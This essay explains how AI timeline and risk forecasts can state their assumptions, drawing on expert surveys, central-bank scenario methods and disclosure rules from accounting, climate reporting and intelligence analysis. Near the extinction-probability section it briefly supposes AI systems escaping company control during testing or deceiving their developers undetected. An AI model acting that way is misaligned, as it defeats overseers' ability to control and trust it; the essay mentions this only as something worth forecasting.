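In a simple case, a forecaster could allow for the forecast's own effect on the government. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 40 per cent if the government does nothing and 10 per cent if it acts. Suppose also that the government's chance of acting equals the risk the forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 40 per cent, the government has a 40 per cent chance of acting, and the true risk falls to 28 per cent. If the forecaster publishes 28 per cent instead, the government is less likely to act, and the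 true risk rises to about 32 per cent. Only a forecast of about 31 per cent is still correct after the government has read it.

No real forecaster knows a government's reactions this well, but a forecaster can state whether a figure describes the risk before or after people respond to the forecast. In the example, the forecaster could accurately write, "We estimate a 40 per cent risk if the government does nothing, and we are publishing this to persuade it to act." A later fall in the risk would not make that statement wrong.

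The AI Futures Project's forecast dates assume that nobody slows AI development, so they will no longer apply if the project's own campaign for a slowdown succeeds. According to Semafor, its plan *AI 2040: Plan A* calls on the United States and China to cooperate on pausing the most advanced AI research for a couple of years. The forecasts support the case for a pause because an early date leaves less time to prepare.

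Semafor's columnist finds the plan attractive but compares it to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders set aside politics and greed. A reader who agrees will think a pause is unlikely and may treat the group's dates as nearly unconditional. Kokotajlo presumably gives the pause a better chance, since he campaigns for it. He and that reader can use the same conditional date but would make different unconditional forecasts from it.

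Campaigning doesn't show that a forecast is biased. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the plan's goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and AI companies have their own reasons to publish early dates, since these help them to raise money. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That would deal with the companies' interests but not with a forecaster's political aims, so forecasters should declare those too. A group that campaigns for a slowdown could write:

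> We estimated these dates assuming that no company or government deliberately slows AI development. We are campaigning for a slowdown and hope this assumption proves wrong. The forecast itself may lead officials to slow AI development or investors to fund faster development. We have not adjusted the dates for either effect.

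## Giving the assumptions probabilities and combining them with scenarios

An official who receives a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown still has to plan for the possibility of one. To turn the forecast into an overall probability, the official needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance that the forecast event happens despite one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a slowdown is 30 per cent, and that AI has a 60 per cent chance of doing month-long software projects by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 10 per cent chance with one.

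| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of arrival in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Slowdown | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Overall | 100% | | 45% |

This calculation uses the *law of total probability*. The forecaster divides the future into cases so that exactly one will happen, multiplies the chance of each case by the chance of the event in that case, and adds the results. With *A* for arrival, *S* for a slowdown and a vertical bar for "given", the sum is:

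P(A) = P(A | no S) × P(no S) + P(A | S) × P(S)

Tom's 42 per cent came from the same sum, except that he gave the system no chance of arriving by 2028 after a blockade.

Readers who know the inputs can replace any they disagree with. In this example, every 10 points added to the chance of a slowdown take 5 points off the overall chance, so a reader who puts a slowdown at 50 per cent gets 35 per cent. Readers can also split a case that seems too coarse. The 30 per cent might consist of a 20 per cent chance of a short slowdown, in which the chance of arrival is 15 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of a long one, in which it is zero. The total is still 45 per cent, but a reader who thinks any slowdown would be long can now calculate a total of 42 per cent.

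### Fast progress makes a slowdown more likely

The sum gives the wrong answer if the forecaster misinterprets the 60 per cent. Suppose AI could progress quickly or slowly, and that rapid progress would alarm governments into acting.

| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this path | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a slowdown | 50% | 10% |
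| Chance of arrival after a slowdown | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of arrival, slowdowns counted | 50% | 28% |

Averaged over the two paths, the chance of arrival if nobody slows development is still 60 per cent and the chance of a slowdown is still 30 per cent. But the overall chance of arrival falls from 45 per cent to 39 per cent, because slowdowns mostly happen on the fast path, where they prevent many of the arrivals counted in the 60 per cent.

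The law of total probability still holds, but "without a slowdown" can mean two things. A forecaster may imagine a world where nobody is able to slow AI down, which gives a 60 per cent chance of arrival, or may consider only the futures in which no slowdown occurs, which gives about 51 per cent. The formula uses the second figure, which is lower because governments are more likely to have left AI alone if progress was slow.

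The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns, so they are more like Halstead's 60 per cent than the 45 per cent that the official in the earlier example reached by allowing for a slowdown. If fast progress makes a slowdown more likely, the official's 45 per cent is too high. A forecaster can prevent this mistake by stating the chance of a slowdown separately for fast and slow progress.

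It is easy to make a similar mistake with a long list of conditions. Suppose a forecast requires that investors keep paying, that chips keep arriving and that no government halts training, and that each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 51 per cent chance that all of them hold, but only if the conditions are independent, and a war over Taiwan could break all three at once. If such a war has a 10 per cent chance and would break all three, and each condition otherwise fails independently about 11 per cent of the time, each still has an 80 per cent chance of holding, but the chance that all of them hold is 63 per cent.

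Without information about how the conditions are linked, a reader can only place the joint chance between 40 and 80 per cent. It is 80 per cent if the conditions always fail together and 40 per cent if no two ever fail together.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such links. One remedy they review is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects, with a table of conditional probabilities for each event. The fast and slow paths above form a very small network, with arrows from the pace of progress to the slowdown and from both to the arrival.

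### An expert panel's date for AGI

Forecasts often contain a condition that people leave out when they quote them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a standing panel of AI experts, surveyed in April and May. The institute defined AGI strictly. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

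The experts estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer was 80 per cent. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100, and the median was 2050. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80 per cent gives the overall chance.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
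|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, because 80 per cent of 62.5 is 50. If the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in 2057 or 2058. The institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", so a reader who saw only that heading would place the 50 per cent date seven or eight years too early.

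Unlike "no deliberate slowdown", this condition concerns the forecast event itself. The published question doesn't exclude wars or bans, so respondents should already have allowed for them in both answers. A reader who lowered the 40 per cent to allow for a slowdown would be counting it twice.

The 40 per cent is also only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Suppose there are three experts:

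| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians of the two answers gives 40 per cent, although the median expert's overall chance is 25 per cent. The institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each person's answers first and publishing the median of the results. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80 per cent, with a conditional median of 2047, so the same approximation puts their overall chance by 2047 at 40 per cent.

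### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Asking the same people for both conditional and unconditional forecasts allows a direct comparison. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago written with the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents first gave an unconditional forecast of American economic growth, then forecast it under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

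| Scenario | Freelance software work | Research | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Does almost all jobs that take five days | Makes rapid advances in solar cells in automated laboratories | Do the dishes as fast as people |
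| Rapid | Outperforms all freelance software engineers | Finishes years of research in months or days | Help in any home or factory |

An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use these abilities, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay adoption.

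On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14.0 per cent. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45.0 per cent and the rapid one 12.6 per cent. The table shows the median growth forecasts, with the two groups of AI specialists combined.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
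|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The gap between the economists' 2.5 and 3.5 per cent has two causes. They think rapid progress is unlikely, and they think it would add only about a percentage point to growth. The law of total probability also works for averages, so it can show which matters more. If growth in the late 2040s averages 2.5 per cent overall and 3.5 per cent in the 14 per cent of futures with rapid progress, it has to average about 2.3 per cent in the rest. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 40 per cent would then lift overall growth only to 2.8 per cent. (The published figures are medians, so this is a rough check.)

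Economists who became convinced that AI was advancing very fast would therefore barely change their growth forecasts unless they also changed their views on what such AI does to an economy. Those views vary widely. The economists' pooled growth forecasts for 2025–2029 under rapid progress range from 1.2 per cent at the 10th percentile to 6.4 per cent at the 90th, compared with 0.7 to 4.6 per cent overall. Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long run stemmed more from beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI than from beliefs about its pace. Economists who expected modest effects mostly cited slow adoption, but also trade wars, ageing populations and shortages of power and chips. Several of these are institutional assumptions, which an average growth rate does not show.

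Publishing the conditional forecasts also makes the study easier to update. The probabilities people gave the three scenarios depend on how fast AI seemed to be improving at the time, so someone using them today should probably collect new ones. The forecast of growth under rapid progress depends much less on the date of the survey.

The difference between two conditional forecasts still doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Economists expect 55.0 per cent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59.2 per cent if it is slow, a gap equivalent to about 11 million people today. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly that many lost jobs to AI, but they warn that a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

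The weights are also limited because respondents had to divide 100 per cent among three scenarios, with no "none of these" option. Someone who expected AI to stall well short of the slow scenario had to assign that probability to "slow". Respondents also had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would judge the closest match, which could differ from their own judgement. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error connected with this kind of framing.

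### Matching scenarios to a distribution

Central banks have a method for identifying what a set of scenarios omits. Their staff write scenarios to help policymakers think about what could go wrong, and separately estimate how likely growth or inflation is to reach various levels. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, a Federal Reserve paper by Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), points out that the two exercises are often presented side by side with nothing connecting them. A policymaker could read how a financial crisis might cause a recession, and see that the risk of recession had risen, without learning how likely that particular recession was.

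*Scenario synthesis* links the two. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, developed it in roughly these steps:

1. Staff write a central forecast and several scenarios, each with its own assumptions.
2. They turn each scenario into a full probability distribution. A scenario often comes with a single figure, such as growth of minus 1 per cent, so they take the distribution around the central forecast and change it as little as possible until it agrees with that figure.
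3. They obtain a *reference distribution* from a separate source, such as a statistical model. It describes the whole range of outcomes without assuming any one scenario.
4. They add a *backstop*, an artificial distribution wide enough to include outcomes that the scenarios miss.
5. A computer mixes all these distributions in different proportions until the mixture matches the reference as closely as possible. The proportions are the scenarios' weights.

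The method measures how closely the mixture matches the reference by how often someone who sees a single outcome would guess wrong about which of the two it came from. The more often the guess is wrong, the closer the match. If the two distributions are identical, the guess will be wrong half the time.

To see how the backstop works, suppose a think tank has written two scenarios for when AI will do month-long software projects, one at full speed and one with a short pause.

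| | By the end of 2028 | 2029–2032 | After 2032 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 70% | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Short pause | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Backstop | 20% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Reference | 45% | 35% | 20% | |

With these weights, the mixture matches the reference exactly. It couldn't without the backstop, because neither scenario gives more than a 10 per cent chance to dates after 2032, and the reference gives 20 per cent. The backstop's 30 per cent weight is a sign that the think tank needs another scenario, perhaps one with a long ban or a technical plateau, although the method can't be used to determine which.

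Adrian and colleagues tested the method on scenarios Federal Reserve staff wrote in December 2007. One described a credit crunch, but the set covered only a limited part of the risk of a slump, and the recession that followed was worse than any of the scenarios. The weights also changed sharply with the choice of reference distribution. The scenarios from December 2018 came much closer to covering the risks, although the 2025 paper had found that both sets lacked a very bad case.

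The Bank of England has tried the method on three scenarios from its April 2026 Monetary Policy Report. Energy prices rose briefly in Scenario A and stayed high for longer in B. In C they rose sharply and remained high, and they also pushed up wages and other prices much more. Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Making scenarios add up*, compared the scenarios with the inflation that British firms said they expected in a survey. B received nearly two-thirds of the weight, C a third and A almost none. Together the scenarios covered 99 per cent of the risks in each part of the distribution that the staff examined, but without C they covered only 87 to 89 per cent.

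When the Bank's staff used interest rates instead of inflation, with a reference distribution from financial markets, scenarios A and B together received three-fifths of the weight and C received two-fifths. Without C, the scenarios covered only 41 per cent of the risks of higher rates, so C was even more useful for interest rates than for inflation. The staff now plan to consider several variables jointly.

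A high weight means only that a scenario matches the reference better than the others in the set, so *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* warns against reading B's weight as a two-thirds chance that Scenario B will happen. A scenario can also receive almost no weight because another one covers the same outcomes. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used to choose weights by judgement and combine their scenarios into one distribution. Weights chosen this way do express a belief about how likely each scenario is, but they depend on who chooses them.

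AI forecasters would struggle to supply several of these inputs. They have no reference distribution comparable to one built from decades of growth figures. Expert surveys and forecasting platforms could provide one, but many participants have read the same well-known scenarios, so a close match between a scenario and their forecasts might only show that the scenarios had influenced them. AI scenarios tend to give one date for each event instead of a distribution. Forecasters also don't agree on what would count as AGI, so they can't check their AGI forecasts against an agreed measure, as a central bank can check its inflation forecasts against an official figure every month.

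A rough version is still possible. On the approximate figures above, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 20 per cent chance of not arriving before 2100. If AGI arrives before 2040 in all of a think tank's scenarios, they cover only outcomes that the panel considers about 20 per cent likely. The think tank may have good reasons to disagree, but it should explain them or add a scenario in which AGI arrives later.

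### Who writes the story and who estimates its chance

Writers may overestimate the chances of their own scenario, which is one reason to have someone else estimate them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an arrangement. An agency writes a detailed account of an AI catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do, and they keep revising their estimates in light of real events. The agency combines the results into an updated estimate of the risk, publishes it with the account, and begins writing about another catastrophe.

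The model behind the proposal sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Underwriters can price only the first two kinds, so each new story gives them another catastrophe to price. The stories also counter what Nassim Taleb has called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible. In the simplest version of the model, catastrophes of a given type occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If one occurs every 50 years on average and costs $100 billion on average, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues think detailed stories can also calm people, because an implausible disaster becomes easier to dismiss when someone has to write out every step.

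The proposal is modelled on American terrorism insurance. In one official exercise, insurers were asked to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Because the exercise was mainly about losses, it supports only that half of the proposal. Exact details make losses easier to estimate, since an insurer can look up the buildings nearby, but they also make the scenario extremely unlikely. Underwriters would have to estimate the chance of a broader class of events, such as any AI-assisted attack on payment networks that costs more than $1 billion, and use the scenario as one example of it.

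Touzet and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite. They define risk modelling as the "tight integration" of building scenarios and estimating risks, and they complain that most existing work on AI treats the two separately. For example, developers measure what a model can do without tracing how that ability would lead to harm. But integrating the two tasks doesn't require the same people to do both. Scenario writers could set out steps that others can estimate, and the estimators could give the chance of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If an estimator finds that the chance of a step depends on something missing from the scenario, the writers can add it.

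### Breaking a scenario into shorter questions

A scenario set in 2035 gives forecasters nothing to score for years. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, an article that *Foreign Affairs* first published in 2020, propose combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasts to get round this. The interview with Peter Scoblic in Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020) describes how scenarios can generate "question clusters", groups of testable hypotheses that forecasters can then work on. For a story in which a foreign intelligence service copies an American AI system, a cluster might contain these questions:

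- Will a leading AI company report the theft of a model before July 2027?
- Will the American government set compulsory security standards for AI companies by the end of 2027?
- Will a foreign company release a model suspiciously similar to an unreleased American one?

The third question needs a clearer test than "suspiciously similar" before anyone can score it. The answers matter to the extent that they are more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose an official gives the story a 20 per cent chance, and puts the chance of a company reporting a theft by July 2027 at 40 per cent if the story is on course and 10 per cent if it isn't. A reported theft would raise the story's chance to 50 per cent. If July passes without one, the chance falls to about 14 per cent.

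Pieces of evidence can also depend on each other. A single burglary might lead to both a reported theft and new security standards, and an official who treated these as independent evidence would become too confident in the story.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* is a five-step method from RAND's forecasting initiative and draws on Scoblic and Tetlock's article. It involves subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. It concentrates on factors that are both important to the policy and uncertain, because learning about those is most likely to change a decision. One trial examined how the AI industry would change after companies released AI agents as desktop products.

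### Are extinction probabilities any use to governments?

All these methods assume that someone can estimate the probabilities sensibly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that nobody can do so for human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic.

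Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, which nobody has observed hitting Earth, because they have a physical theory and thousands of smaller impacts to extrapolate from, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

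A forecaster's good track record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimate of a rare risk is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports a probability below 1 per cent. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But the floor affects only about one forecast in a hundred, and each time it changes the score very slightly. Telling the two forecasters apart would take around a hundred million scored forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

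titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, reaches a similar conclusion from the available data. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe present systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check. They object to governments basing restrictions, such as limits on releasing open models, on a probability that nobody can justify to the people those restrictions burden.

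Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers still make claims about risk, only less clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will interpret "negligible" differently. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, also thinks that watching a probability change is useful. The platform's forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while commentators were still contradicting one another. The invasion began 13 days later. This is good evidence that forecasting can be useful for wars a few weeks ahead, but it doesn't answer the argument that extinction is different.

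Stating probabilities as numbers also lets readers find contradictions that words like "negligible" and "worrying" would hide. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* unintentionally provides an example. An imaginary sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at about one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 per cent. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right. By the law of total probability, the overall risk must be at least 1 per cent of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's estimate.

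The same law weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's explanations for high estimates. They argue that scoring rules severely penalise forecasters for giving too low a probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. The overall probability is the average of the four, about 2.8 per cent, which is well above most of the range because the 10 per cent contributes most of the total. That is the right number for deciding whether a precaution is worth taking, whatever the scoring rule. It still depends on how much credence the 10 per cent deserves, and Narayanan and Kapoor's other arguments apply fully to that question.

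Their scepticism also applies to their own recommendations. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate.

Some decisions can be made despite the disagreement. A precaution worth taking at a risk of 0.1 per cent would be justified on the estimates of at least three-quarters of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament and at least half of the superforecasters. One that requires a risk of 5 per cent would be unjustified on the estimates of at least half of the experts and at least three-quarters of the superforecasters. Between those thresholds, the decision depends on whose estimate the official believes, and no track record can settle that. The official would do better to ask forecasters about earlier steps on the path to disaster, such as whether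 companies will lose control of an AI system during testing or fail to notice when one deceives them. Those forecasts can be wrong too, but the official will be able to check them within a few years.

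## Disclosure rules in accounting, climate, health and AI law

People who forecast AI risk usually don't have to state their assumptions, but rules in some other fields require it. Companies must list their assumptions if they want an accountant to examine their forecasts, and so must many companies that report on climate risk. American intelligence analysts must point out their most important assumptions. A European code of practice now places a similar requirement on the AI companies that sign it.

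### Forecasts that accountants examine

The attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) define two kinds of prospective financial statements. A *financial forecast* presents the results a company expects, given the conditions it expects and the actions it expects to take. A *financial projection* presents the results it would expect under one or more *hypothetical assumptions*, which need not be likely. For example, a bakery chain seeking a loan might forecast its results with the two new shops it plans to open, and project its results if the bank lent it enough to open five.

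Forecasts and projections must both include a summary of significant assumptions and a warning that actual results may differ. A projection must also identify its hypothetical assumptions. The standards bind the accountant rather than the company. An accountant may not examine a forecast that omits its assumptions altogether, and must give an adverse opinion if a significant one is missing. A bank may refuse to lend without the accountant's report, so the company has a reason to disclose its assumptions.

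An accountant's report on a projection is also meant only for people who deal directly with the company, such as the bank, unless the projection accompanies a forecast. Unlike a newspaper reader, the bank can ask why the projection assumes five shops. A similar rule might have stopped newspapers from mistaking the AI Futures Project's projection for Daniel Kokotajlo's own forecast in December 2025.

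The AICPA's guide to the standards lets companies leave out some basic assumptions common to nearly all forecasts, such as continued peace, unless there is a reasonable possibility that conditions will change. Under the same rule, an AI forecast that depends on chips from Taiwan would have to state that it assumes continued peace, because a blockade is a reasonable possibility.

International Accounting Standard 36 goes further on growth. When a company buys a business for more than its assets are worth, it records the difference as goodwill, and it must check every year that the business is still worth that much. The check often relies on a forecast of future cash. The company then has to disclose:

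- the key assumptions behind the forecast, and whether they reflect past experience or outside sources
- how many years its detailed forecast covers
- the growth rate it uses after those years, with a justification if that rate is above the long-term average for the industry or country

If a reasonably possible change in a key assumption would make the business worth less than its recorded value, the company must also disclose how large a change that would take. An AI forecaster can do the same calculation. Suppose the best AI systems have a time horizon of 16 hours at the start of 2027, and a forecaster expects them to reach a working month by the end of 2028. That leaves 24 months for about 3.4 doublings, so the forecast fails if the doubling time is longer than about seven months. If the forecaster expects a doubling time of four months, they can publish both figures to show how much room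 for error there is.

### A list of subjects for climate scenarios

IFRS S2, a climate reporting standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued in 2023, requires companies to use scenarios to assess how well their business would withstand climate change. It applies where a country has adopted it or a company has chosen to follow it. Under paragraph 22, a company must name its scenarios and their sources, explain why they are relevant, and give the period and the parts of the business they cover. It must also state its key assumptions on five listed subjects, each of which has a rough counterpart in AI forecasting.

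| Subject in IFRS S2 | Counterpart in an AI forecast |
|---|---|
| Climate policies where the company operates | Laws on training and releasing models, export controls |
| Macroeconomic trends | Investment in AI, the cost of borrowing |
| National or regional conditions, such as weather and infrastructure | Chip factories, grid connections, planning permits |
| Energy use and mix | Electricity for data centres |
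| Developments in technology | Algorithmic progress, AI's contribution to research |

Companies can choose their own climate scenarios and don't have to give probabilities. But each must disclose whether one of its scenarios matches the latest international climate agreement, which gives investors a common point of comparison between companies such as a steelmaker and an airline. AI forecasters have no equivalent agreement. They might use "no deliberate slowdown" as a common scenario, if enough of them agreed on what counts as a slowdown.

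IFRS S2 lets a small company write a simple narrative where a large one would build a model. A company that omits its assumptions can't claim to comply with the ISSB's standards, and in a country that has written IFRS S2 into law, the regulator may also penalize the company.

### Rules for government forecasters

A 1985 law sets the main institutional assumption of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effect of legislation for the US Congress. The CBO must assume, with a few exceptions, that existing tax and spending laws will stay as they are. It points out that the resulting baseline is not a prediction of what Congress will do. In January 2025 it projected that federal revenue would rise from 17.1 per cent of national income that year to 18.2 per cent in 2027, partly because many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025. Few people in Washington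 expected Congress to let them all expire, and in July Congress made most of them permanent.

The baseline predicted events poorly, but it was useful because both parties could measure the cost of extending the tax cuts from the same starting point. An AI forecaster using the same convention would include laws that have passed but not yet taken effect, and leave out bills still under debate, however likely they are to pass. The convention would cover less of what matters for AI, because much of the pace of AI depends on company policy, and a company can change its rules on training or release very quickly.

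American intelligence analysts work under *Intelligence Community Directive 203*, which grew out of the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. In 2004 a Senate committee found that analysts had based judgements on earlier judgements without carrying over the uncertainty. The directive therefore requires analysts to distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgements. For example, "The company has ordered 200,000 chips" is information, and "The chips will arrive on time" is an assumption. "The company will probably train a much larger model next year" is a judgement that depends on both.

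Analysts must state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important information gap. They must also explain how their judgement would change if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would lead them to revise that judgement, such as a late shipment. There is no fine for leaving this out, but reviewers in the agencies and in the office of the Director of National Intelligence grade samples of reports against the standards.

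A rule about form can also exclude the forecasts that officials most need. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. A new kind of AI accident might fail either test because so little is known about it. Ranking risks by likelihood doesn't guarantee good assumptions either. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

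### Epidemic forecasts

*Recommended reporting guidelines for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) sets out EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist for epidemic forecasting papers. Only one item concerns the model's assumptions, which authors should document with references. To help readers judge the forecast later, authors should also state whether they made it in real time or afterwards, compare it with a simpler model where they can, and publish it with a time stamp if possible. The checklist is voluntary, although a journal editor could return a paper that doesn't follow it.

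The item on assumptions doesn't single out government measures, which greatly affected forecasts in 2020. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published COVID-19 forecasts from many research groups, it sorted the models by whether they assumed that existing restrictions would stay in place or that people's contacts would change. A reader who saw two very different projected death tolls could check whether the groups disagreed about the virus or about the lockdown. A similar label would also have explained the gap between Ruth's forecast and Tom's.

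### Do people comply, and does it help?

Companies usually disclose the assumptions that a rule requires, but often in words that could describe any company. In 2013 the European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed how 235 companies had applied the goodwill standard. Most of the main disclosures were there, but many were boilerplate. A bakery that writes "Management based sales growth on past experience and its expectations for the market" has arguably complied, yet a reader can't tell whether it assumed 2 or 12 per cent sales growth.

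Voluntary climate reporting produced more gaps. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, whose recommendations the ISSB later built into IFRS S2, reviewed reports for 2021 from about 1,400 companies. Only 16 per cent described how their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, the lowest rate for any of the task force's 11 recommendations. *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) used a language model trained to classify climate disclosures, and concluded that companies that publicly supported the task force mostly engaged in cheap talk and reported mainly on climate risks that mattered little to their business.

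Investors respond to specific disclosures. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how often American companies mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts when describing their risks. Share prices reacted more strongly to more specific descriptions, and analysts seemed better able to assess the company's risk. *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (Hutton, Miller and Skinner, 2003) found that share prices responded to bad news in a company's profit forecast regardless of what accompanied it, but to good news only when the company added predictions that people could later check, such as expected sales.

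These are correlations, and companies that write specific disclosures may differ from others in other ways. Still, the second result makes sense for AI. An AI company stands to gain from publishing an early date for a powerful system, so investors or officials may reasonably discount the date unless the company also states how much compute it expects to have.

Checking whether someone has followed a standard can be difficult. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems against criteria from *Intelligence Community Directive 203*. Individual grades were unreliable even though the graders had been trained. Averaging several people's grades worked well, and the researchers recommend at least three graders for each report.

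Medicine has the most evidence on reporting checklists. A review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) compared clinical trials in journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist with trials in journals that did not. Reporting looked more complete in endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five differences were statistically significant, and many of the trials still left out important details. An unenforced checklist for forecasts would probably help about as modestly.

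### Timeline estimates in the European Code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the *systemic risks* of their most capable general-purpose models, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, security or society. Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments. The first is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how the company manages these risks.

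For most systemic risks, a company divides its models into *risk tiers*, usually by what they can do. Under Measure 1.1, the company's framework must include an estimate of when it "reasonably" foresees having a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. If a company defines three tiers for cyberattacks and its best model is in the first, it must estimate when it will have a model in the second. It makes a separate estimate for each risk that has tiers, so a company that judges manipulation by some other method doesn't have to give a date for it.

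The measure permits time ranges or probability distributions but doesn't require either. The requirement about assumptions is firmer: estimates "will be supported by justifications, including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". No current AI rule comes closer to the summary of assumptions required in accounting, and this one covers institutional assumptions as well as growth. But it has no equivalent of the five subjects in IFRS S2, so a company could write "We assume that current trends continue and note considerable uncertainty" and claim to have complied.

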